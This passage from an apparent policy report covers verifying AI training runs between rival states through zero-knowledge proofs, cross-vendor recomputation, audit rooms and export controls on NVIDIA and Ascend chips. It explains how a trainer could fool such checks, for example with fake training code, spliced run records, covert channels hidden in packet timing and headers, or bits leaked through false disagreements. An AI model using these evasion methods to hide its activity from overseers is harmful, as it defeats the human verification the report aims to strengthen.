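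The cost of adaptation, E, is mostly engineers' time and hardly depends on how many steps the verifier re-runs. If 30 engineers worked for a year at $300,000 each, E would be $9 million. That would nearly double the cost of a $10 million training run but add less than 1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion run. Later runs could reuse much of the work, although new chips and number formats would require more engineering.

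### Proving a step instead of repeating it

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a second vendor's accelerator. It lets the trainer show that it ran a stated computation correctly without revealing its private data. The trainer rewrites the computation as equations over whole numbers, commits to every intermediate value, and generates a short proof that the equations hold. The verifier can check this proof on an ordinary computer. A tampered accelerator might prevent the trainer from producing a valid proof, but the chance that a false proof would pass is negligible.

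The difficulty is the time it takes to generate the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) timed *VeriLoRA* (2025), a system that proves steps of LoRA fine-tuning. On an NVIDIA A100, proving one step for a 7-billion-weight model took between 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as the step itself. Ordinary training is much harder to prove, because LoRA trains only a small set of weights added to a finished model and leaves the original weights fixed.

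*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs of LoRA steps. Proofs of complete training steps exist only for much smaller models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per step for Kaizen, a system tested on the image classifier VGG-11.

| What the proof covers | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete training step (Kaizen) | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes | Not given |
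| A LoRA step on 2,048 tokens (*VeriLoRA*, timed by Xia and colleagues) | 7 billion weights | 253 s | 40 s |
| The same | 13 billion weights | 327 s | 47 s |
| A LoRA step on 2,048 tokens (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | Size not given | 17 to 31 s | 0.008 s |

The systems ran on different hardware, so their times aren't directly comparable, but none of the systems is close to practical for a large run. If proving a step takes 10,000 times as long as running it, proofs for 5 per cent of the steps would take as much computing time as 500 ordinary training runs. Re-running the same steps with CertiSum-like software, on a chip one-fifth as fast, would take about a third of the computing time of one run.

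The number format is another obstacle. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured convert the model to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers before producing a proof. A proof would therefore not match a run in bfloat16, and the trainer would have to use, from the start, a format the proof system can handle.

To avoid the computation needed to prove training, Liang and colleagues have the trainer prove how well the finished model performs. The trainer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model did on them. For a 13-billion-weight model and a 512-token test, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and this time doesn't grow with the length of training. Such a proof can confirm a claim about the model's abilities, but it can't replace checking training steps, because a back door would stay hidden unless the auditor's texts happened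 to include its trigger.

Proofs might take a manageable amount of computation at the end of a dispute. Once the parties have narrowed it to one matrix multiplication, the trainer could prove that it did that operation correctly without revealing the weights to the referee. With exact sums, the operation is already whole-number arithmetic, which suits the proof systems well.

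## How could rival states compare results without exposing the model?

To repeat a training step, a verifier needs the checkpoint, the batch of data and the training code, which are what a trainer most wants to keep secret. A checkpoint contains the model itself, so a verifier that copied one could use the model or go on training it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that a government may come to guard such information as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. A hash lets the verifier recognise the right checkpoint, but nobody can recompute a step from a hash. The main designs therefore bring the secret material and the verifier's machine together in a closed place and let out only a short verdict.

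### Joint laboratories and separate programmes

Members of a joint laboratory, such as a data centre shared by four governments, already share the model, so each can install its own accelerators beside the main cluster and repeat training steps on them. If they have agreed that nobody may take away a private copy, they also have to search people and equipment leaving the building and limit what the checking machines can send out. They can also tie the run to the agreed code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals in which training starts only after every required party has signed the run cryptographically.

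Separate national programmes are harder to check than a joint laboratory. Each state might train its own models and promise the others to declare its large training runs. The verifier then has no right to see the model, and it suspects the trainer as well as the chips, because the trainer may have declared one run and carried out another. The trainer suspects that the verifier wants to steal the model. A joint laboratory could use a simpler version of the designs for separate programmes.

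### Trusted data centres and small clusters

In a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which the trainer keeps everything needed to repeat its runs, including checkpoints, data, settings and random seeds. A data centre that all sides trust not to leak repeats parts of those runs and reports only whether the results match. If the confirmed work accounts for nearly all of the trainer's chip-hours, too few remain for a large forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart thought states could set up the registry within a year, but that re-running would take one to five years to develop, partly because it needs computers that all sides trust.

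Baker and colleagues propose smaller "trusted clusters" and divide the job of guarding them between the verifier and the trainer. The verifier supplies, secures and operates the chips, so it has reason to believe their results. The trainer controls an outer room around the chips, and its guards block radio signals, perhaps with a large metal cage, and make sure the operators carry no data out.

The verifier might prefer the same type of chip as the trainer because it could run the trainer's code unchanged. But if that type has a back door, the second run may repeat any error the back door caused in the first. Baker and colleagues suggest having the trainer convert its code to run on the verifier's own hardware. This is a cross-vendor check, although they present it as one precaution among several. They also suggest emulating the trainer's chips in software, which an expert they interviewed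 expected to cost about 10,000 times as much as running the chips themselves.

Converting the code doesn't help if the code itself cheats. A dishonest trainer could write a "training" program that ignores the gradients and loads finished weights hidden in the data. The hashes would still match. Baker and colleagues would therefore require the code to have the structure of ordinary training:

gₜ = ∇L(Wₜ)

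Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ + u(g₁, …, gₜ)

Here gₜ is the gradient of the loss on the batch for step t, and u is the update rule, which must be short and simple. The verifier's program connects these parts and gives each one only the data it needs. The verifier can also replace the trainer's gradient routine with its own, which it would do anyway if each side wrote its own numerical library.

A trainer might also join records of two different runs. Every step would then be genuine except the one at the join, which a random sample would probably miss. Baker and colleagues recommend checking every segment with tests that need little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. They also recommend making the starting weights and the order of the data verifiably random, so that the trainer can't choose them to reach a result it has prepared. Researchers have tested these defences only a little, and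 new attacks may get past them.

Even a perfect re-run doesn't show that the cluster did no other work. In 2025, Harack and colleagues at Oxford proposed "digital perimeters", which record hashes of the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that does this. Network taps copy the traffic on a cable and send it to a processor that hashes it. The gateway also changes the timing of data packets and overwrites parts of their headers with random numbers, because a cheat could hide messages in either. The two sides generate these numbers together, using a protocol equivalent to a coin toss, so neither can choose them.

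### Machines that only one side trusts

Cankaya's 2026 working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives the most complete design for an audit between hostile states. It abandons the search for a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya notes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics for inspecting nuclear weapons and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Other researchers have built hardware Trojans by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any circuits, and these changes are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the chips' own security features still fall well short of stopping a state with physical access, although the gap is narrowing.

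In Cankaya's design, each side relies only on processors made in its own country. The parts that both sides must trust contain no digital logic. One is an optical splitter, which can be two glass fibres fused together so that both carry a copy of the same signal. Another is a data diode, which lets signals travel in only one direction. Inspectors from both sides can examine these parts under a microscope or take any of them to a laboratory without warning.

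The audit room is inside the trainer's data centre and connects to the outside only through a few controlled optical links. It holds at least three small clusters, one trusted by the trainer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters should use hardware and software from different sources and share as little code as possible.

A processor simple enough for a government to verify completely is far too slow to repeat a training step. Cankaya therefore divides each cluster into an "instructor", a minimal, domestically made device, and an "executor", an ordinary accelerator that need not be trusted. The instructor gives the executor the inputs but withholds the trainer's claimed result, so a compromised executor can't copy the expected answer. The instructor then compares the two results itself.

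Withholding the answer doesn't protect the check if the verifier's executor contains the same implant as the trainer's chips, so the executor needs to come from another vendor, preferably in the verifier's own country. The third party has fewer options, because few countries outside the United States and China make accelerators for large-scale training. It may have to combine a domestically made instructor with a foreign executor, whose suppliers may also serve one of the rivals.

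| Equipment | Who supplies or controls it | How the other side protects itself |
|---|---|---|
| Main training cluster | Trainer | Verifier has randomly chosen steps repeated |
| Network taps that hash the records | Verifier | Trainer recomputes every hash and sees everything the taps send |
| Three clusters in the audit room | Trainer, verifier and third party, one each | The clusters compare verdicts before anything leaves |
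| Device that forwards messages out of the building | Trainer | Verifier's equipment checks that the message is unchanged |
| Splitters and data diodes | Either side | Both sides inspect them |

### One audited step, from commitment to verdict

Cankaya follows a single request to a finished model through this system. A training step could take much the same route. Suppose an American trainer uses NVIDIA GPUs and a Chinese verifier uses Ascend chips, and both follow arithmetic that gives identical bits, such as exact sums. An audit of step 5,001 would then run as follows:

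1. **Commitment.** The trainer saves the training states before and after the step. As they travel to storage, the verifier's tap hashes them and sends only the hashes out of the building. The trainer recomputes the hashes to make sure that they contain nothing else, and keeps the states, the batch of data and the code.
2. **Challenge.** Later, the verifier picks the step at random and sends its hashes into the audit room through a data diode.
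3. **Delivery.** The trainer sends the starting state, the data and the code into the room. Splitters give all three clusters the same copy.
4. **Identity check.** Each instructor hashes what it received and compares the results with the commitments. If something is missing or doesn't match, the trainer has failed the audit.
5. **Recomputation.** Each executor runs the step without being told the claimed result. Its instructor hashes the new training state and compares this hash with the trainer's commitment.
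6. **Comparison.** The clusters compare their verdicts. If all three agree, each signs the same short message, which contains the challenged hashes and the word "pass" or "fail".
7. **Release.** The trainer's forwarding device converts the optical message to an electrical signal and back, and sends it at a time that the verifier's machine can't control. This removes anything hidden in the light or the timing. A splitter returns a copy to the verifier's equipment in the room, which checks that the trainer hasn't changed the verdict.

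The checkpoint never leaves the trainer's building, even encrypted. For a model the size of OPEN-1B, about 16 gigabytes of training state enter the room, and a message of perhaps a few hundred bytes comes out.

Cankaya would get identical results by a different method. The trainer would record its chip model, software versions, batch sizes and division of work among chips, and an emulator in the room would reproduce the resulting arithmetic in software. The trainer could keep using its normal software, except for operations whose order depends on timing. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on a finished model with 4 billion weights, using an emulator that he hadn't optimised for speed. He has not demonstrated it on a training step, which also requires calculating the gradients and running the optimizer.

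Random audits can deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, even if most of its violations would go unnoticed. Cankaya borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, that loss must be more than ten times the expected gain. This deterrent offers little protection against a state that no longer cares whether it is caught.

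### When the machines disagree

In Cankaya's draft, if the clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the room and an investigation begins. He doesn't specify how the investigation would work because he considers this partly a political question. He warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation, while a cheater could take advantage of a verifier that routinely dismissed mismatches as faults. The parties should therefore test the system for common false alarms and agree in advance how to investigate other mismatches.

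The third party's cluster can at least show where to look first:

| Clusters that reproduce the trainer's committed result | First place to look |
|---|---|
| None | Main training cluster, or a false declaration |
| Trainer's only | The trainer's type of chip or its software |
| Trainer's and third party's | Verifier's cluster |
| Verifier's and third party's | Trainer's cluster in the audit room |

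If two of the clusters use chips from the same vendor, their agreement is weak evidence that the result is correct, and a Chinese verifier might reject a majority result that came from American accelerators.

The parties could rely less on the vote by using the referee procedure from *Verde* inside the room. The trainer's and verifier's clusters would find the first operation on which they disagreed, and the third party's instructor would recompute it without the disputed weights leaving the room. With exact sums, the trainer's and verifier's instructors could also recompute the operation. Each government would then have the answer from a processor it trusts, and the governments would need the third party's answer only if those two processors still disagreed.

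A third party could instead run the whole inspection. Baker and colleagues expect a trainer to trust a neutral inspector more than a rival, but it would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. As a compromise, they suggest a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries for some of its work.

### Could the room leak?

The trainer's strongest objection is that the audit room gives a rival's programmable computer access to the trainer's most valuable secrets. The rival could program the computer to try to send them out by radio, by sound or through the power lines.

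Cankaya accepts some leakage from the main cluster, where a cheating trainer might try to smuggle out the results of hidden work. He thinks defenders can realistically keep secret channels there below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, copying a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would take about 500 years. The audit room needs a much stricter standard, because even a few bits could reveal something important, such as a detail of the model's design. He argues that the trainer can shield and guard this room much more heavily than a whole data centre, because it may be as small as three server racks.

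The verdict can also leak information. A malicious cluster could send a secret bit by reporting a false disagreement whenever the bit was a 1. Each audit would then reveal one bit, however well the trainer shielded the room. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on such faults, beyond which the trainer could treat them as suspicious, but this reduces the leak without preventing it.

Arms control offers partial precedents. Two US systems for inspecting nuclear warheads, CIVET and TRIS, analyse secret radiation measurements in a closed device and keep the measurements from the inspectors. CIVET releases only a go or no-go result. These devices perform one narrow calculation, but the audit room has to run changing software on powerful processors. Cankaya lists installing the rival machines safely, and even powering them, as unsolved problems.

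### Does the design suit training?

Cankaya designed the system mainly for models in use. A group of a few hundred accelerators can answer requests on its own, and only text and other modest traffic has to cross its boundary, so network taps can record all of it. Chips that train a model together exchange gradients at very high speed, so either the monitored boundary has to enclose the whole training cluster or the taps have to sample the internal links. The hardware firm Amodo is still investigating whether optical splitters work reliably on links that fast.

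Exposing the model is a greater risk when looking for undeclared work than when checking declared steps. A cross-vendor check needs hashes of the training states, but not a record of every message between the chips. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway between the data centre and the outside world, which could supplement this check by making it harder to export the results of secret work. They acknowledge that the gateway would not directly prevent secret work, and their estimates assume that the data centre mainly answers customers' requests.

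Synchronized training is also hard to divide into small pieces. Every accelerator contributes to each update, so one step of a very large run may be too much work for three racks. Suppose the main cluster has 100,000 accelerators and takes 28 seconds per step. A rack with 72 equally fast accelerators would need about 11 hours to repeat one step, even at perfect efficiency. Checking 300 steps, enough to detect widespread tampering, would take about four and a half months. With chips one-fifth as fast, it would take almost two years.

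The trainer could divide the work into smaller pieces by committing to each server's gradient subtotal and to every sum that combines them. The verifier could then repeat one server's share or one addition. Repeating a share computed by eight accelerators would take about three seconds on the same rack. But each check would cover much less of the run, and the trainer would have to store or regenerate subtotals as large as the model.

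Other training methods are easier to divide into separate pieces of work. In DiLoCo, for example, groups of machines train separately for many steps and only occasionally combine their changes, so an auditor could repeat one group's work between two exchanges. But the same methods would help a state hide a forbidden run by spreading it across several small data centres, which is why Scher and Thiergart treat progress in distributed training mainly as a threat to verification.

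### What the pilots have built

Engineers have begun to build parts of these systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published in 2026, Amodo and the startup Lucid Computing describe two projects:

- **Amodo** is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It combines network taps with DiFR, a statistical method for checking a finished model's outputs when exact repetition isn't possible. Amodo is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and ways to prove that a machine's memory has been wiped.
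- **Lucid** runs a test site with NVIDIA H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes.

The two companies report no results from Amodo's recomputation pilot and don't mention a second chip vendor or a second state. DiFR also tests a different claim than a cross-vendor training check would, because it examines a finished model's outputs and allows for numerical differences.

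Cankaya and colleagues' gateway exists only as a design, although they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. According to Cankaya, the prototype for SAFER PATH, the earlier proposal to run one program on processors from several vendors, had 30 identical cores on a single chip, so it didn't test diverse hardware. The closest test of the recomputation itself is still CertiSum's, which got matching results on AMD and NVIDIA chips, but one research team controlled both machines and had no secrets to protect from a rival.

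## Do export controls let the parties obtain each other's chips?

American and Chinese teams would face legal obstacles if they tried to repeat CertiSum's experiment with NVIDIA and Ascend machines side by side. As of December 2026, the United States requires a licence to export advanced accelerators to China and warns companies everywhere against using Huawei's recent Ascend chips. China admits few American chips. The legal obstacles are smallest if each side keeps its chips at home, but then the trainer has to send its model to a rival.

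### American chips for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips may leave the country. It rates them by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. NVIDIA's H200 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

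Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse a licence to send such a chip to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. AMD's MI350X, NVIDIA's B200 and Google's Ironwood TPU each have a TPP of about 37,000, so BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for them.

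The limit also affects the choice of method. Both chips in CertiSum's cross-vendor test are too fast to qualify. The H200 and the MI325X have no native 4-bit arithmetic, so they would run the method more slowly.

An exporter who wants case-by-case review has to accept several conditions:

- The sale must not delay any American customer's order, and the total TPP shipped to China must not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same product.
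- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its customers, describe its physical security and name its remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
- No military or military-intelligence body may use the chips, even remotely.
- A buyer that rents out computing must not pass on weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees.

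A verification team from China's armed forces or intelligence services would therefore be ineligible. If a joint project rented H200s from a Chinese cloud company, the licence would have to name every party that would receive a checkpoint.

A Chinese party that fears tampering could also reasonably object to the testing rule, because it puts the chips in a rival's territory just before delivery. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but each shipment has to pass through the United States, where the chips are tested and the government collects a 25 per cent tariff.

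Export controls also restrict the movement of chips already in China. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), BIS still presumes denial for re-exports and for transfers within China. A Chinese company that wanted to hand over some of its H200s to a checking project would probably need a new licence, which BIS would refuse by default.

### What reached China in 2026

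Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but few chips arrived at first. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. The main obstacle was on the Chinese side. James (2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The US licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

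By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

On 17 November, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. She gave no reason. NVIDIA had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The company didn't break that figure down, so Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions against treating it as H200 revenue alone. NVIDIA had also asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips in China, but the US government never agreed, according to The Straits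 Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

A project that needed H200s in China would therefore need an American export licence, a Chinese import licence and a willing seller. The site could also be a problem. In November 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and that centres less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. Beijing did not publish the order, so its exact scope is unclear, but a verification centre run by the Chinese government could fall under it because it would be state-funded almost by definition.

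### Renting chips, and access to TPUs

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing from data centres in other countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS reviews these applications case by case.

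Splitting the chips between sites doesn't avoid the limit, because it applies to linked data centres as a group. The limit also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

The rule could still change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to say providing computing capacity was not an export. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it.

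Remote access matters most for TPUs because Google has mainly rented them out through its cloud instead of selling them, although The Information reported in November 2025 that Google was discussing putting TPUs in Meta's own data centres. An American company that trains on NVIDIA chips can easily rent TPUs as a second platform. A Chinese company that used more than about 325 Ironwood chips in a data centre outside the United States would now exceed the 12-million limit. The rule doesn't appear to cover TPUs inside the United States, because nobody exports them.

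A rented TPU also gives a suspicious verifier little assurance. Google designs the chip, runs the host computer and controls the firmware, and the verifier can't move the machine into a guarded room or open it up.

### Ascend chips outside China

US law also covers chips that Chinese companies design. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warns that Huawei probably developed or produced its recent Ascend chips, naming the 910B, 910C and 910D, in violation of US export rules, because the designers used American software or the factory used equipment derived from American technology. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, transport, store, use or service an item if they know of such a violation. The guidance applies to people "in the United States and abroad", and penalties include fines and imprisonment.

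The list gives only examples, and the same presumption covers any Chinese chip that meets the technical definition of an advanced accelerator. The Ascend 950 is probably fast enough to qualify. The later rules on American chips don't appear to relax the guidance.

BIS can still authorise a particular use, and it will not act against anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities. Under the second provision, an American laboratory could probably buy an Ascend chip and measure how its matrix unit rounds, as Khattak and colleagues did with AMD's. Using a cluster of Ascend chips to audit someone's training run would go well beyond that provision.

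China could also restrict exports of its own chips. Its export control law requires licences for sensitive goods, but it is unclear whether Huawei's Ascend accelerators need one. Supply is a more immediate limit, since Huawei can't make enough of them for its customers in China.

### Four places to run the check

The parties could put both kinds of chip in one building in the United States, China or a third country, or they could each keep their own chips at home and exchange files.

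| Arrangement | Barred unless BIS agrees | Needs a licence | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the United States | Use of recent Ascend chips | Nothing for American chips, which stay in the country | Whether China would let the Ascend chips leave |
| Both in China | American chips faster than the H200 class; American inspectors' use of Ascend chips | H200 or MI325X, from both governments | Whether a state-funded site may have them |
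| Both in a third country | Use of recent Ascend chips; American chips bought by a Chinese party | American chips for certain countries, or for data centres that serve Chinese companies above the limit | Whether receiving a verdict counts as access to computing power |
| Chips at home, files travel | Nothing that concerns the accelerators themselves | Possibly some software and technical documents | How far Americans may help; whether China restricts its own models and code |

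If the trainer is American, the main cluster needs no export licence, but the Chinese verifier's small Ascend cluster in the audit room poses a legal problem. The prohibition could apply to the verifier, the haulier that delivers the racks, the owner of the building and the engineers who maintain the machines. One written authorisation from BIS could protect all of them, so the US government could remove this obstacle on its own.

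In the reverse case, a Chinese company trains on Ascend chips and an American verifier brings H200s to China. The verifier would need an export licence even if Americans operated the chips, because the requirement depends on where the chips go. Its staff would also risk breaking the prohibition if they ran anything on the trainer's Ascend machines.

American export controls still apply if the parties put the chips in a neutral country. BIS has required a licence since 2023 for any Chinese-headquartered buyer, wherever it is located, and restated the rule in May 2026, according to National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). Since November, exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have also needed licences, except for American-owned recipients that meet reporting rules. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates,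 with an exception for approved organisations.

Whether an installation needs a licence then depends partly on its size. A rack of 72 H200s has a TPP of about 1.1 million, less than a tenth of the November limit. If an American company owned the rack, and the Chinese party neither paid for it nor used more than half of the data centre's capacity remotely, the rack might not need a licence in many countries. A large run on a joint laboratory's main cluster would almost certainly need one if China were a partner, because BIS counts computing as provided "for" a Chinese company if a customer uses it to train a model for that company.

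### Sending the weights instead

The two sides can check each other's training without obtaining each other's chips. An American verifier can repeat a Chinese trainer's steps on NVIDIA hardware, and a Chinese verifier can repeat an American trainer's steps on Ascend hardware.

The US has loosened its controls on the files. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control on the weights of advanced AI models, which BIS never enforced. The November 2026 rule deleted it. A checkpoint from an American run therefore no longer falls under a specific export control, although a licence for H200s can still restrict weights trained on them. Hashes and verdicts are unlikely to cause difficulty, since they contain no usable technology.

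It's less certain whether the parties can share code, because the controls on advanced chips also cover related software and technology. A detailed description of how a matrix unit works might count as controlled technology. US rules generally don't apply to material that anyone can freely obtain, so the parties could reduce the risk by publishing their common arithmetic specification and the routines that follow it.

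Technical help may need a licence even when nothing crosses a border. In May 2025, BIS drew attention to controls on Americans who support the training of AI models that they know Chinese companies will use, according to Crowell's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. The controls mainly target weapons and military intelligence, and it is unclear whether they would cover debugging a shared library for a verification project. China's catalogue of restricted technology exports includes some AI techniques, so a Chinese trainer might need its government's approval to send weights or code abroad.

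The larger problem is secrecy. The verifier gets the whole model, which the audit room was meant to prevent, so this arrangement suits only models the trainer is willing to share.

Export controls would still allow a useful trial. CertiSum's tests used a model that anyone can download. An American laboratory could train it for 200 steps on NVIDIA or AMD chips, a Chinese university could do the same on Ascend 950s, and both could publish their hashes without exchanging chips or secrets. The American side would have to avoid sending controlled software to Huawei, which is on a US trade blacklist, but the Chinese team could write its own routines from a public specification.

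### Lawful ways round the obstacle

The most direct solution is a treaty exemption or a licence written for the project. US export rules already contain an exception that covers inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, as well as some equipment that the US government sends abroad for its own staff. Neither inspection body checks AI agreements, so the two governments would have to add a new provision covering both American chips sent to China and Ascend chips used in the United States.

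An exemption keeps the two platforms fully independent, but it makes the check depend on continued permission. If Washington could revoke the licence at any time, it could stop an audit by Chinese inspectors just as they began to find mismatches. Withdrawing from a treaty would be harder than revoking an ordinary licence.

The parties could avoid much of the licensing by using chips below the control thresholds. The main controls on advanced accelerators don't cover chips with a TPP below 1,600, about a tenth of the H200's, although bans on military and blacklisted buyers still apply. NVIDIA's old T4, one of the GPUs on which Arun and colleagues tested RepOps, is below this threshold. If the auditor's chips ran at a tenth of the speed of the trainer's, a 5 per cent audit would need half as many chips as the main run. That would be 24 chips for a run like OPEN-1B's on 48 H100s, but 50,000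 for a run on 100,000 H100s.

An old chip is slower and may be less independent. A T4 would be a poor check on a newer NVIDIA GPU if the company's firmware or compiler were the problem, but like Wheeler's old compilers, it predates any recent implant. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips* distinguishes the three listed chips from the original Ascend 910, which Huawei bought legally from TSMC in 2019 and 2020. A foreign verifier might be able to use an original 910, subject to legal advice, but it would come from the same foundry as NVIDIA's chips.

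Ordinary processors are even easier to obtain, and each government can choose a different design, such as China's Loongson processors, which have their own instruction set. If sums are computed exactly, any of these processors can reproduce an accelerator's result, but they are slower, so the parties can check less of the training run. If a processor were 200 times slower than the trainer's accelerator, a 5 per cent audit would need ten processors for each accelerator. That many processors would be feasible for a small model or for settling a dispute about one operation, but not for routine audits of a very large run.

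Finally, a project could pair vendors from friendly countries, or from the same country. NVIDIA and AMD chips, the pair that CertiSum tested, can be used together in the United States without an export licence. This would help the United States and its allies find ordinary faults, or sabotage at one company. It would do little to reassure China, because the US government has legal power over both suppliers and they share a foundry. A Chinese pair would have the same weakness from the American point of view.

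Vendors from other countries could help, but the November rule makes it harder for some of them to get chips made. Holland & Knight note that designers based in countries such as Israel can't qualify as "authorized", so factories anywhere need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips to them unless BIS has already approved the company.

### Would a checking cluster weaken the controls?

Supporters of strict controls want to preserve the American advantage in computing power. BIS argues in the November rule that large amounts of computing power would help China train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". From this point of view, an exemption for verification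 is a new loophole, because inspectors might lose access to the chips once they are in China, and other buyers might ask for similar treatment.

Others in government have accepted limited sales. When BIS made H200 sales to China possible in January, it quoted Kessler as saying that selling the chip there under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". His argument was about commerce, but it shows that the US government doesn't regard every accelerator in China as an unacceptable loss.

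The case for a verification exemption is that a small cluster would add almost nothing to China's capacity. A rack of 72 H200s is less than 1 per cent of what each of several Chinese internet companies had obtained by November, and about 0.01 per cent of the stock waiting in Hong Kong. BIS's limit for remote access is roughly ten such racks. The conclusion that an exemption would do little harm is an inference from these figures, not a finding by BIS.

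The inference is weaker for large runs. A verifier would need about 5,000 chips as fast as the H100 to keep up with a 5 per cent audit of a run on 100,000 H100s. Their combined TPP would be more than six times the November limit. A verifier that accepted long delays could use fewer chips. Counting chips also leaves out what the Chinese side would learn. Engineers from both countries would have to find and fix faults in Huawei's software, like those Wen and colleagues reported, to make an Ascend chip's results match an NVIDIA chip's bit for bit. Those fixes could make Ascend a better platform for training in general, which might matter more to an American official than one rack of H200s.

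The American controls also help verification by giving China a strong reason to build its own accelerators, memory and software. Beijing's import limits add to that incentive. As the two supply chains separate, matching results from an NVIDIA chip and an Ascend chip will become stronger evidence.
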